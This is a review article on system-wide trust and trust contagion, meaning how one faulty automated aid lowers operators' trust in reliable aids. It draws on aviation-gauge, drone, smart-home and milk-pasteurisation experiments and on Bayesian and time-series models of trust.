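# System-wide trust and trust contagion across multiple automated aids

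## What it means for trust to spread from one aid to another

System-wide trust is the tendency to judge several automated aids as one unit, so that when one aid starts making mistakes, people trust the others less too. Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013) set up a typical case in *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*. Participants watched eight gauges for system failures, and each gauge had its own aid that gave recommendations. The first gauge's aid was right 70% of the time, while the other seven were always right. An operator who notices the first aid's mistakes may come to doubt only that aid or all eight.

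Since the early 1990s, human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have examined whether losing trust in one aid lowers trust in others, and their results conflict. Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022) summarise the history in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*. In early studies of a simulated pasteurisation plant, operators lost trust only in the subsystem that failed. In later studies with cockpit gauges and drones, participants also lost some trust in aids that had never failed, and they tended to respond more slowly, perform worse and double-check aids unnecessarily.

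### Aids, alarms and trust

An aid is any device or program that monitors, diagnoses, advises or acts for a person, and the operator is the person who uses or supervises it. An aid's reliability is the share of cases it gets right. This figure doesn't distinguish between false alarms (alarms when there is no fault) and misses (faults that raise no alarm).

Suppose an aid checks a gauge 100 times, the gauge is faulty 50 of those times, and the aid is 70% reliable. If all 30 errors are false alarms, the operator hears 80 alarms, 30 of them false, but can be sure there is no fault when the aid is silent. If all 30 are misses, the operator hears only 20 alarms, all genuine, but the gauge is faulty in 30 of the 80 checks that raise no alarm. Operators therefore have reason to hesitate when an alarm sounds if false alarms are frequent, and to keep watching the gauge when no alarm sounds if misses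 are frequent.

Researchers therefore separate compliance, acting when an aid raises an alarm, from reliance, not intervening while the aid is silent. *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (2016), a doctoral dissertation, links the two behaviours to two separate kinds of trust. If that is right, false alarms on one gauge might make people slower to act on alarms elsewhere without making them watch the silent gauges more closely. Studies of AI advice use "reliance" more broadly, to include accepting the aid's answer. For example, *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) counts people as relying on an AI system when they accept its output instead of acting independently.

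Trust is an attitude, whereas compliance and reliance are behaviours. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, a review that later work on multiple aids often cites, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. In their account, beliefs about the aid (such as "it is right about seven times in ten") shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the aid or not, and that intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow.

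### The two strategies and the range between them

The names of the two strategies come from *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Keller and Rice, 2009). In that study, 36 people monitored two gauges during a tracking task that simulated a drone flight. Each gauge had its own aid, and the two aids differed in reliability. An operator with component-specific trust keeps a separate estimate of each aid's reliability. An operator with system-wide trust combines experience with both aids into one estimate for the whole system. Keller and Rice concluded that their participants used system-wide trust.

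Taken literally, this is a strong claim, since it means that people trust a good aid and a poor one equally. Later authors use the term more loosely. Lopez and colleagues count any contamination between components as system-wide trust, and say an operator has component-specific trust only if one aid's errors leave trust in the others unchanged. Some invented ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100, illustrate the range between the extremes when aid A starts to err and aid B never does.

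| Situation | Trust in A | Trust in B |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison group: both aids reliable | 90 | 90 |
| A errs, trust is fully component-specific | 50 | 90 |
| A errs, trust spreads in part | 55 | 80 |
| A errs, trust is fully system-wide | 70 | 70 |

In the third row, the operator clearly tells the aids apart but still trusts B ten points less than the comparison group does. This counts as system-wide trust only on the loose definition, not the literal one. Real results often look like this row. Lopez and colleagues report that Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016), in *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents*, found that people who received feedback on every component did not trust all of them equally, but one unreliable component still lowered trust in the reliable ones. Readers therefore need the numbers to know how much trust in the reliable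 aids fell, because the statement that people "use a system-wide strategy" doesn't specify it.

Lee and See earlier described the same range using the term functional specificity. They call trust functionally specific when it reflects the capabilities of particular functions or modes, and say specificity is low when trust reflects those of the entire system. They also describe a temporal version, in which trust can follow an aid's moment-to-moment performance or only its long-run average. Calibration is a separate matter of whether the level of trust matches what the automation can do. Trust that exceeds the automation's capabilities is overtrust, which leads to misuse (relying on the aid when one should not), and trust that falls short of them is distrust, which leads to disuse (rejecting good help).

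A person's trust can be well calibrated to a system as a whole but poorly calibrated to every aid in it. Suppose an operator has four aids, three that are always right and one that is right 70% of the time, and expects each to be right 92.5% of the time. That is the correct average for the four aids, but it is 22.5 percentage points too high for the weak aid and 7.5 points too low for each of the others. The operator can then misuse the weak aid and disuse the good ones at the same time. Whether such averaging is reasonable depends on what the operator knows about the aids and how alike they are.

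### Contagion, pull-down and contrast

Trust contagion occurs when a change in trust in one aid moves trust in another in the same direction, without any new evidence about the second aid. Most of the literature concerns one form, the pull-down effect, in which an unreliable aid lowers trust in reliable ones. An unreliable aid could also make a reliable one look better, which is called a contrast effect.

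Ross (2008), in *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids*, a dissertation at the University of Central Florida, gives a numerical example of each. Participants watched video clips from a search of an office building and had to spot terrorists, civilians and bombs, with recommendations from two agents. Some participants had two good agents, some had two poor ones, and some had one of each. Ross also told them whether the agents were two people, two robots of the same type, or two different robots. At the end, they rated their trust in each agent on a nine-point scale.

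Among people who worked with two different robots, a good robot scored 7.34 beside another good robot and 6.64 beside a poor one, a pull-down effect. Contagion also raised scores. A poor agent that participants took for a human scored 5.40 beside another poor one and 6.30 beside a good one. A good agent taken for a human scored 6.65 beside an equally good one but 7.21 beside a poor one, which fits a contrast effect. This last difference is weak evidence because each group had only about 33 people, and a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in six even if the pairing made no difference.

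Pull-down and contrast have opposite effects, so an average can hide both. Ross found that good agents lost 0.23 points on average across all three kinds of agent when their partner was poor (from 7.07 to 6.84), too little to distinguish from chance. Good robots of each kind lost more than half a point (0.70 and 0.58), but the supposed humans gained 0.56, which made the average loss smaller.

### How researchers measure the spread

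An experiment can detect the spread of trust only if it includes a comparison condition in which every aid is reliable. Without that condition, an experimenter with the third row of the table above would see ratings of 55 for the faulty aid and 80 for the good one, and conclude that trust is component-specific. The experimenter needs to know that people rate the same good aid 90 when all the other aids are reliable to see that the faulty aid lowered trust in it.

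Shaw (2022), in *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*, a final report to the US Air Force's research office, describes an experiment of this form. In it, 161 students supervised four simulated drones, each of which flew to targets while a recognition program labelled vehicles in photographs as enemy or friendly. For one group, all four drones labelled every vehicle correctly. For another, the first drone's labels were correct only 70% of the time, while the other three drones' labels were always correct. Any difference between the groups in how they treated those three drones must come from the first drone's errors or from chance. Lopez and colleagues instead compared the same people over time. Their 82 participants used a simulated smart home in which all four lighting subsystems worked perfectly for one block of trials, and then one fell to 60% reliability. This design needs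 fewer people, but trust may also change over time for other reasons, such as boredom.

Experimenters measure trust in a few ways. The simplest is to ask for a trust rating for each aid. Lopez and colleagues asked participants to rate, from 0 to 100, how far they trusted the automation to adjust the lighting in a given room. Biswas and colleagues measured something narrower than trust, how accurate people believed the AI to be, because they could compare a person's stated estimate with the figure that probability theory prescribes. Ross used a behavioural measure, counting how often participants chose the answer that the agent recommended. Such agreement is an imperfect sign of trust, since a person may have reached the same answer from the clip alone.

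Checking is often more informative. Shaw's participants could look at the photograph for up to 2.5 seconds before answering, or accept the label without looking. Checking a perfect drone is unnecessary, so more checks on the perfect drones in the group with one bad drone would suggest that distrust has spread. Shaw's team also expected the spread to show in response time and the accuracy of final answers.

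Trust ratings and behaviour do not always match. Ross found a correlation of only 0.37 between trust ratings and agreement, which means that differences in stated trust account for about 14% of the variation in behaviour. The two measures also gave different results for the mixed pairs. Ratings of poor agents rose when they had a good partner (5.59 to 6.03), while the drop in ratings of good agents was not statistically significant. In behaviour, people agreed with poor agents no more than before, but their agreement with good agents fell from 85% to 83%, a small but statistically significant drop. Lopez and colleagues found that a fault affected ratings more widely than behaviour. When a single voice assistant ran all four rooms, one faulty room changed trust in every room, yet people cut back their use of the automation only in the faulty one. Shaw reports nearly the reverse. When participants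 knew each drone's accuracy and got feedback after each response, they distinguished the bad drone from the good ones in their ratings, but much of the pull-down in performance remained.

Several things could produce such gaps. Lee and See treat trust as only one influence on behaviour, alongside workload, confidence in one's own skill, the effort of switching an aid on and the time available. Someone who is bad at a task may rely on an aid they distrust. Ross points out that timing matters too, because participants rated their trust once, at the end and from memory, but agreed or disagreed with the aids clip by clip, with each new error still in mind. Ross also speculates that people are more cautious in what they do than in what they say. Performance can also suffer without any loss of trust in the good aids, if watching the bad one takes attention away from them. A study that collects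 only ratings therefore cannot show how people would behave, as Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016) acknowledge of their own surveys in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*

### Distrust and its mirror image

Nearly all of this research concerns the spread of distrust. In the standard experiment, people use one faulty aid alongside perfect ones, and trust in a perfect aid has little room to rise. Testing whether a good aid raises trust in a poor one requires two groups, one that uses the poor aid with a good aid and one that uses it with another poor aid. Few studies have this design, which Ross used in his mixed and uniform pairs.

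With AI advice, the question is mostly whether trust in one task raises trust in another. A person who has seen an AI system write code that runs may then ask it about medicine or policy, and may trust those answers more because the code worked. Although this involves only one system, Lee and See's idea of functional specificity still applies, with the tasks as the separate "components". Biswas and colleagues study this arrangement, using one AI system that does several tasks at different levels of accuracy. They note that earlier work on AI mostly involved separate systems or imagined scenarios. The examples they describe are of bad experiences, in which a poor algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated ones or a harmful AI led people to distrust AI systems in general.

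Upward and downward spread also differ in how easily experience corrects them. Lee and See point out that people tend not to use an aid they distrust, so they get little chance to learn that it works. People keep using an aid they trust highly, but they may monitor it less, and their trust can keep growing even while it makes occasional mistakes.

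## Why trust might spread, and when it should

Lopez and colleagues point out that no theory yet predicts when operators will judge several aids together and when separately. But researchers have suggested several reasons why one aid's errors might lower trust in another. Some of these are sensible inferences and others are mistakes. They also lead to different predictions about which aids lose trust, how much, and whether the loss lasts.

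### Grouping by appearance or location

People may treat several aids as one unit because the aids look like one. Lopez and colleagues explain this through mental models, people's working ideas of how a system's parts fit together. Operators rarely see the software, so they divide the system according to what the interface shows them. A car's adaptive cruise control may run on many algorithms, but drivers see a single function. Eight identical gauges on one panel may look like a single product, even if eight unrelated programs run them.

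Lee and See describe a related shortcut, trust by analogy, in which people put an aid in a category and give it the trust they give the category. The alternative is to build trust analytically, from what the aid has done so far. People trust engineers they have never met by analogy, because they know that engineers are trained and regulated. Judging by category takes less effort than keeping track of what each aid has done, but it fails when the person picks the wrong category.

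If grouping causes the spread, trust should move between aids that look alike or sit together, even when nothing else connects them. Making the aids look different should weaken the spread, although small differences may not be enough. Lopez and colleagues describe an experiment in which trust spread even among drones of different colours, wing shapes and sizes, and suggest that participants still saw each one as just another drone. People may also group robots broadly. In Ross's ratings, a poor partner lowered trust in good robots, whether or not the two were of the same type, but did not lower trust in supposed humans. Ross reviews evidence that people expect machines to work perfectly or not at all, but expect humans to make occasional mistakes. A robot's first mistake may therefore lower people's expectations of robots in general.

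The clearest measurements of how similarity affects the spread of trust come from a study of one robot's tasks rather than several aids. In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018) showed 32 people a household robot and a simulated self-driving car. Participants first sorted the tasks by kind, such as picking up objects or crossing a room, and by difficulty. They rated their trust in the robot on three tasks, watched it succeed or fail at two others, and rated the three again. On a seven-point scale, final trust in a household task differed from trust in the task they had watched by 0.28 points when the two were of the same kind and by 1.78 points when they were not. Trust in the other kind of task also changed, but by less.

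Trust also depended on task difficulty. After participants watched the car succeed at a task, their trust in easier tasks differed from their trust in the watched task by 1.25 points, compared with 2.43 points for harder tasks. This is a sensible inference about ability, so the study supports reasoning from similarity as an explanation at least as much as crude grouping.

### Limited attention

An operator who trusts each of eight aids on its own record has to keep eight running tallies while doing the main job. Lee and See argue that people seldom make such calculations, and that under heavy workload they fit new observations into old impressions, sometimes without noticing. An operator who remembers that one gauge has been wrong a few times, but not which one, has little choice but to doubt them all.

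On this account, trust should spread more when designers add aids or give the operator a second task, and less when a display keeps a tally of each aid's successes and failures. Confused memories should also raise trust in the bad aid, since the operator will credit it with some of the other aids' successes.

If watching the bad aid only takes time away from the good ones, performance should suffer across the system, but people should still rate their trust in the good and bad aids differently, much as Shaw found.

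Workload is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Keller and Rice's participants did a tracking task while monitoring two gauges, but Rice and colleagues report that a later experiment with four gauges and no second task gave similar results. Rice and colleagues also found trust contagion in online surveys, where participants only read a short story and rated some devices.

### A general bad feeling

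A failure can annoy or frighten people, and the feeling may affect their judgement of whatever they think about next. Lee and See consider emotion central to trust and argue that it influences deliberate reasoning more than reasoning influences it.

The evidence comes mainly from surveys about imagined failures. Rice and colleagues tested whether about a dozen personal characteristics, including age, income and knowledge of automation, predict how much trust people lose in devices that have not failed. The only useful predictor was how negatively people say they feel when automated devices fail, which accounted for 21% of the variation in lost trust in a story about a flight and 18% in a story about a rental car. Fear of flying did not predict the loss, which suggests that the feeling is specific to failing machines rather than general anxiety.

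In *System Wide Trust*, Mehta and Rice tested whether feelings about a failure explain its effect on trust in the devices that still work. They asked 392 people, half from the United States and half from India, to imagine a flight, and told some of them that the system operating the oxygen masks had failed. They used a mediation analysis to measure how much of the failure's effect on trust remained once feelings were held constant. Among Americans, the link between the failure and trust in the working devices weakened from −0.52 to −0.13, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Among Indians, it weakened from −0.35 to −0.18, so feelings accounted for only part of the effect.

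These figures do not show that the feeling came first. Participants reported their feelings and trust in the same questionnaire, and losing trust in an aircraft could make someone feel bad. In the surveys by Rice and colleagues, participants rated their trust before describing their feelings about failing devices, so the ratings may have influenced the descriptions.

If a bad mood causes the loss of trust, the loss should spread even to things unrelated to the failure. Its size should depend on how unpleasant the failure was rather than on how much it reveals about the other aids, and it should fade as the mood passes, even if the operator learns nothing new. Mehta and Rice found that trust fell in the pilots, the flight attendants and even the airline's chief executive, which looks like an effect of mood. But they also suggest that passengers hold the chief executive responsible for safety,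 in which case the loss of trust is an inference. A better test would ask passengers how much they trust something the airline does not control, such as their own phones.

### Inference from a shared cause

An aid's mistake can be evidence about another aid if the same cause could affect both. Two alarms may use the same temperature sensor, or the same crew may have skipped the calibration of both. In Lee and See's account, people judge automation by its performance (what it does), process (how it works) and purpose (why someone built it), and they use what they know of one to infer the others. Bad performance by one aid may reveal a bad process, and any other aid that shares the process then deserves less trust too.

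If people reason like this, the spread should depend on the cause of the failure. A design fault should lower trust in every aid from the same maker, while dirt on one camera lens should lower trust only in that camera. Telling operators that the aids come from different makers should reduce the spread, even if the aids look identical. Ross reports that Muir and Moray (1996) found a similar pattern in a simulated process plant, where distrust spread to components with a structural, functional or causal link to the faulty one but not to the whole plant. Ross's own data fit less well, because trust did not spread more between two robots of the same type than between two different robots. With such small groups, though, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

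### A benchmark for how far trust should spread

To tell a sensible inference from a mistake, one needs to know how much trust a good aid should lose when its neighbours are poor. A simple formula gives a rough answer:

expected reliability = (κμ + s) / (κ + n)

Here μ is the average reliability of the other aids, n is the number of times the operator has seen whether this aid was right, and s is how many of those times it was right. κ measures how similar the operator thinks the aids are. The formula is an illustration, not a published model of trust across several aids, but it uses standard probability theory and similar models exist.

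Pooling means estimating one aid's reliability partly from the records of others. The operator starts as if they had already seen the aid κ times and it had succeeded at its neighbours' rate, μ. If μ is 0.85 and κ is 10, the operator starts with 8.5 imaginary successes and 1.5 imaginary failures, then adds n real observations of the aid. When n equals κ, the aid's own record and its neighbours' record count equally.

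Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, use the same mathematics for trust that builds from a robot's own performance. They represent trust with a Beta distribution, a probability curve over values from 0 to 1. Two numbers, α and β, set its shape and act roughly as counts of successes and failures. Expected trust is α/(α + β). Setting α to κμ and β to κ(1 − μ) before the first observation gives the pooling formula. *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (2021) reports that Guo and Yang tested their model on data from 39 people working with four simulated drones, and that its typical prediction error was 0.072.

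Soh and colleagues model how trust spreads, although only across one robot's tasks. Their model represents tasks as points in a space, with similar tasks close together. A success at one task raises expected success at the others, and the effect weakens with distance. The model also starts with imaginary observations that represent people's earlier experience, much as κ does. It predicted people's trust in a robot on new tasks better than models that give each robot a single trust score.

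Suppose an aid never makes a mistake, but the aids around it are right 85% of the time on average. The operator should then expect the following reliability:

| How alike the aids seem | Before any observations | After 10 correct answers | After 90 correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly (κ = 2) | 0.85 | 0.975 | 0.997 |
| Moderately (κ = 10) | 0.85 | 0.925 | 0.985 |
| Very (κ = 100) | 0.85 | 0.864 | 0.921 |

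If the other aids had also been perfect, every figure would be 1. With κ at 10, their errors therefore justify lowering trust in this aid by 15 percentage points at first, 7.5 after ten observations and 1.5 after ninety. The two trust strategies are the extremes of the same formula. When κ is zero, the estimate depends only on the aid's own record, which is component-specific trust. As κ becomes very large, the estimate stays at the other aids' average whatever this aid does, which is close to system-wide trust in the literal sense.

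Trust in one aid should depend on the records of the others only when those records carry information about it, and the operator should give them no more weight than they deserve. It can be rational for a faulty aid to lower trust in a good one if the effect fades as the good aid proves itself. If the effect is just as large after many correct answers, the operator is making a mistake, unless there is strong reason to think the aids are nearly identical. To distinguish these cases, an experimenter needs more than a single trust rating at the end of the experiment. The experimenter also needs to know how many times participants saw the good aid succeed, and preferably how their trust changed over time.

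Good neighbours can also justify too much trust in a poor aid for a while. Under the formula, an aid that is right 70% of the time but surrounded by perfect aids has an expected reliability of 1 before any observations. With κ at 10 and a typical record, this falls to 0.85 after ten observations and 0.73 after ninety. Pooling can never produce a contrast effect, because it always moves the estimate towards the neighbours' average.

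### When behaviour should spread further than trust

Even a small doubt can justify checking an aid's answers if errors are serious enough. Suppose an uncaught error is 100 times as bad as having to make a check, so that checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of error exceeds 1%. For the faultless aid with moderately similar neighbours, the estimated chance of error after n correct answers is 1.5/(10 + n), which drops to 1% only when n reaches 140. Until then the operator has good reason to keep checking, even once they expect the aid to be right almost 99% of the time. An experimenter who counts checks could mistake this continued checking for an irrational loss of trust.

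Lopez and colleagues give another example, a processing plant that is safe only if every subsystem works. If one subsystem becomes unreliable, the operator may be right to stop using all of them while still trusting the others, because the plant can be unsafe however well they work. Lopez and colleagues suggest that designers might want to encourage system-wide trust in this case, but strictly the operator needs to make a system-wide decision rather than adjust their trust in every subsystem.

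### What happens without feedback

In the formula, n counts only the occasions on which the operator learns whether the aid was right. Without this outcome feedback, n stays at zero however often the operator uses the aid, and the estimate stays at μ, so it depends entirely on the other aids' record. Disuse also keeps n low. Checking a good aid can therefore be worth the effort, because the operator learns from the checks that it is good.

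Blair, Sandry and Rice (2012), in *An Expansion of System Wide Trust Theory Using in-Vehicle Automation*, studied a case close to this one. Their participants had only limited information about how reliable one in-car device was. That device's reliability influenced how reliable they judged other in-car devices to be and how much they trusted them. This may have been reasonable, since they had so little else to go on. The surveys of airline passengers are similar, because the story gives no information about whether the autopilot or the landing gear works. However, passengers know that aircraft usually land safely, which should limit how much one faulty oxygen mask system lowers their trust in the other systems.

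Lee and See describe the same shift from general to specific evidence in trust between people. Past experience of similar situations sets the initial level of trust. A person's general tendency to trust matters most when the situation is ambiguous, and it matters less as the relationship develops.

### Averaging and the size of the system

Keller and Rice's inference that operators average across aids can be tested. If one aid is 70% reliable and the rest are perfect, each extra perfect aid raises the average, so operators who average should lose less trust in the perfect aids when the system is larger. The table compares this predicted loss with the loss predicted by pooling at κ = 10.

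| Number of aids | System average | Loss of trust in a perfect aid under full averaging | Loss under pooling, before any observations | Loss under pooling, after 10 correct answers | Loss under pooling, after 90 correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 15 points | 30 points | 15 points | 3 points |
| 4 | 92.5% | 7.5 points | 10 points | 5 points | 1 point |
| 8 | 96.25% | 3.75 points | 4.3 points | 2.1 points | 0.4 points |

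Pooling predicts a larger initial loss than full averaging because μ excludes the aid in question. The 30-point loss it predicts for two aids is probably too large, since the formula treats μ as known and one other aid is too few to estimate an average well. Both accounts predict a weaker spread in larger systems, but the loss fades over time under pooling and stays constant under full averaging.

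The number of aids also helps to separate the other causes. If a loss of trust spreads because operators struggle to remember which aid is which, adding aids should make the spread worse. If it spreads because the failure leaves a bad feeling, the number of working aids should matter little. An equal loss of trust with two aids and with eight would count against both averaging and pooling. Experimenters have since moved from two gauges to four and then eight, partly because one bad aid made up half the system in the original study, as Rice and colleagues explain.

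### How alike the aids really are

The main difficulty with the benchmark is choosing κ. The right value depends on how much the aids' true reliabilities vary. If they average 85%, a κ of 10 is right when their standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) is about 11 percentage points. A κ of 100 suits a standard deviation of less than 4 points, and a κ of 2 suits one of about 21. Operators seldom know how much reliabilities vary. They may know that two aids share a maker or a maintenance crew, but not how often such aids fail together.

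An operator who sees one aid fail three times in ten while its neighbour never fails has learned that the two aids are not very alike. The operator should then lower κ as well as raise the estimate for the good aid. A large pull-down is therefore hard to defend after long experience with clear feedback.

Letting one poor aid lower trust in the others is easier to defend early in an experiment. Experimenters choose each aid's reliability, so they can put a poor aid next to perfect ones even though no shared fault connects them. Participants don't know this at the start. If the devices they use elsewhere tend to go wrong together, because the same company built them cheaply or nobody maintained them, they have good reason to expect the same in the laboratory. Their first doubts about the good aids would then be reasonable but mistaken.

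## Process-control simulations

If doubts about a good aid fade as the operator watches it work, distrust should spread least among people who have used a system for many hours. Some of the earliest experiments on trust in automation gave participants that much practice at running a simulated pasteurisation plant. Participants took over from the automation whenever they wished and rated their trust as they went.

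### The plant and its faults

*Trust in automation. Part II* (Muir and Moray, 1996) used a simulated plant that pasteurises milk. Jieun Lee rebuilt the program for a doctoral thesis, *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020), which describes how it works. Raw milk enters a main vat, and a pump sends it through a heater to a three-way valve. If the milk is between 70 and 85°C, the valve sends it to the output vat. It returns cooler milk to the main vat and discards hotter milk, which is burnt. The operator tries to pasteurise as much milk as possible without letting the main vat run dry, which would shut the plant down.

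Operators set the heater's steam by hand. They can type in a flow rate for the pump or switch it to an automatic mode that matches the flow of milk into the plant. The valve operates automatically.

The faults affect the pump's control and its display. In Jieun Lee's version, the pump delivers exactly the rate requested, 10% more, or a rate that varies at random around the request. Separately, the screen shows the true rate, a rate 10% too high, or one with random error. Combining these gives nine plants, and the one with no errors serves as the comparison. Each operator ran all nine, four times each. After every run, they marked on 100 mm lines how much they trusted the pump overall, its response to commands, and its display.

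### Spread within the pump, but not beyond it

Muir and Moray found that distrust in one function of a component lowered trust in another function of the same component, but not in an independent automatic component of the same plant or in other systems. The two functions were evidently the pump's control and display, and the independent component the valve. Jieun Lee reports that the original experiment found no significant effect for the valve.

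The spread of distrust between the control and display functions may not be contagion in the strict sense, because one reading can be evidence against both. Suppose an operator asks for 20 litres a second and the screen shows 22. The pump may be delivering 10% too much, or it may be delivering the right amount while the display reads 10% too high. The operator can distinguish the two faults only by the level of milk in the vat, so it is reasonable to doubt both functions after seeing the screen.

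In Jieun Lee's replication, nine of the twelve operators noticed that something was wrong but could not say how the control errors differed from the display errors. Muir and Moray's operators seem to have found the two easier to tell apart. Lee suggests that Muir and Moray's pump may have run faster (80 litres a second instead of 20), which would have made the errors more visible.

The valve result matters more for system-wide trust, but the evidence for it is limited. Jieun Lee describes twelve participants as an increase on the original number, so Muir and Moray had fewer. Samples this small can miss a modest effect. Among the nine operators whose data Lee analysed, overall trust in the pump averaged 83 out of 100 when the display was accurate and 75 when it varied at random, a gap that only just reached statistical significance. The pull-down that Ross found among robots was about as large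 relative to its scale, so a similar loss of trust in the valve could easily have gone undetected.

The pooling formula also predicts a small loss of trust for operators who had spent hours watching the valve sort milk correctly. Finding no effect is therefore consistent with component-specific trust, but also with operators who pool their trust across components at first and then learn about each one from experience.

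The result also does not show why trust spread between the pump's two functions but not to the valve. The two functions share a cause, but they also appear to belong to a single machine, whereas the valve is a separate machine with a different job. The same pattern would appear whether operators reasoned from the shared cause or grouped the functions by appearance.

### What the replications tested

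Muir had proposed that trust in a machine rests first on predictability (whether the operator can foresee what it does from moment to moment), then on dependability (whether they can count on it to do its job), and finally on faith (whether they expect it to cope with future situations). In this experiment, Muir and Moray found evidence for the reverse order, with faith the best predictor of overall trust at the start. Many later authors built on that finding.

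Jieun Lee tested it again with twelve male students at a Japanese university, three of whom let the plant crash and were excluded from the analysis. Dependability was the best predictor of overall trust at every stage. After the first training session, it accounted for 92% of the variation, compared with 83% for predictability and 69% for faith. These percentages add up to more than 100 because operators gave similar answers to all three questions, so the data don't separate the three ideas well.

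*Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* (Long, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports two more experiments, the second with engineering students like those in the original. In both, dependability was again the best early predictor, and predictability and faith mattered later.

Neither replication tested whether distrust spreads between components. Jieun Lee asked only about the pump because Muir and Moray had found no effect on the valve. Long and colleagues set out to test the order in which trust develops, and drew conclusions only about that. FORRT's catalogue of replication attempts lists the journal version of Lee's study as a failed replication of *Trust in automation. Part II*, but the failure concerns the order of faith, dependability and predictability. The finding about the valve therefore still rests on the original small experiment.

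Jieun Lee's data give weak evidence on whether trust spreads between parts of the pump. Averaged over the three kinds of control, operators' trust in the pump's response to commands was 84 when the display was accurate and 77 when it varied at random. Their trust in the display fell less, from 82 to 78. Display errors seem to have hurt trust in the control at least as much as trust in the display, as one would expect if operators could not tell which was at fault. But neither rating differed reliably between conditions.

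### How trust changes from trial to trial

A 1992 experiment by Lee and Moray studied how trust changes as faults come and go. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023) says that participants ran a plant that pasteurised orange juice and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each of 60 trials over three days. Some faults were brief and others lasted. John Lee's related dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), reports that the effects of both kinds of fault were spread over several trials.

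Lee and Moray call their model of these changes a "trust transfer function". In engineering, a transfer function describes how a system's output responds over time to its inputs. Here the inputs are faults and performance, and the output is trust, so the term does not refer to trust spreading from one aid to another.

Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, a US Air Force report that adapts the model for pilots, give the fitted equation. With the products multiplied out, it is:

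T(t) = 0.57 T(t−1) − 0.74 F(t) + 0.296 F(t−1) + 0.062 P(t) − 0.013 P(t−1)

T is trust in the system, t is the current trial and t−1 is the previous trial. P is the plant's performance as a percentage of the best possible. F is the size of the fault, meaning how far the automation's output differs from what the operator asked for. It is 0 when there is no fault, and 1, 2, 3 or 4 for average errors of 15%, 20%, 30% or 35%.

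Under the first term, 57% of any earlier gain or loss in trust carries over to the next trial. The positive term for the previous fault cancels part of that carry-over, so operators react most strongly when a fault first appears. The table shows what the equation predicts for the largest fault if performance stays the same.

| Trial | Change in trust if the fault lasts one trial | Change in trust if the fault continues |
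|---|---|---|
| Fault appears | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| One trial later | −0.5 | −3.5 |
| Two trials later | −0.3 | −3.8 |
| Three trials later | −0.2 | −3.9 |
| Long run | 0 | −4.1 |

According to Jieun Lee's summary, trust in the experiment was lowest when a fault first appeared, then partly recovered even while the fault continued. If the size of the fault is constant, the equation can produce this recovery only through better performance, as operators learn to work around the problem.

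Under the pooling formula, one failure after ninety successes barely changes the estimate, whereas in Lee and Moray's equation, a fault of a given size lowers trust by the same amount on the first trial as on the sixtieth. Moray told Raeth and Reising that adding events from further back did not improve the fit. If people's trust in a good aid also works this way, a long run of successes may protect that trust less than the pooling formula implies.

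The equation cannot show whether that happens, because T is a single rating for the whole system, with no separate terms for trust in the pump and trust in anything else. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues add that the model does not explain why these influences should simply add up, and that it may apply only to the experiment that produced it.

### Trust against self-confidence

Losing trust in an automatic controller does not always lead people to switch it off. Lee and Moray proposed that the choice depends on how trust compares with self-confidence, the operator's belief that they can do the job by hand. When trust is higher, operators tend to use the automation, and when self-confidence is higher, they tend to take over. The version that Raeth and Reising give, from a 1994 paper by the same pair, has this form:

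A(t) = φ A(t−1) + b [T(t) − S(t)] + c B + e(t)

A is how much of the work the operator gives to the automation, T is trust, and S is self-confidence. B is the operator's general bias for or against automation, and e represents random influences. The weights φ, b and c set how much each part matters. Because of habit and bias, operators don't switch to manual control at the exact moment trust falls below self-confidence.

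In his dissertation, John Lee tested a model of this kind on a plant with three automatic controllers. The model accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used the controllers. A further experiment with different fault conditions produced similar results, and the bias the model assigned to each operator matched that operator's general attitude to automation.

This rule makes contagion harder to detect from behaviour. Suppose an operator trusts two controllers at 9 out of 10 and rates their own skill at 7. The first controller fails, and trust in it drops to 5, so the operator takes over its job. Trust in the second falls to 8, which is contagion, but the operator leaves that controller on because 8 is still above 7. An experimenter who counts only switches to manual control would conclude that trust was component-specific. This could help explain why participants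 in the smart-home study by Lopez and colleagues lost some trust in every room but reduced their use of the automation only in the faulty one.

The opposite mistake is also possible. An hour of running the first job by hand may raise the operator's self-confidence to 9. If that confidence extends to the second job, the operator may run that job by hand too, even if their trust in its controller never changed. The experimenter would see use of a good controller fall after a fault in the neighbouring one and could mistake this for a pull-down effect.

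The two milk experiments suggest that use of automated aids can vary widely for reasons other than their reliability. Jieun Lee's operators left the pump on automatic 64% of the time, compared with 12% in the original experiment. Lee suggests that people have grown used to automation since the 1980s, or that early difficulty with manual control left the students with little confidence. In interviews, participants said they found the task hard and expected the automatic mode to score better. Three participants used only manual control and three used only automatic. The correlation between trust and time on automatic was only 0.31, whereas Muir and Moray had found a strong correlation.

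Where operators look may reveal more about their trust than which mode they choose. Muir and Moray found that people monitored automation less when they trusted it more, and John Lee found that operators checked untrusted controllers more often. Closer monitoring lets operators see whether a distrusted controller has recovered.

### Experience and its limits

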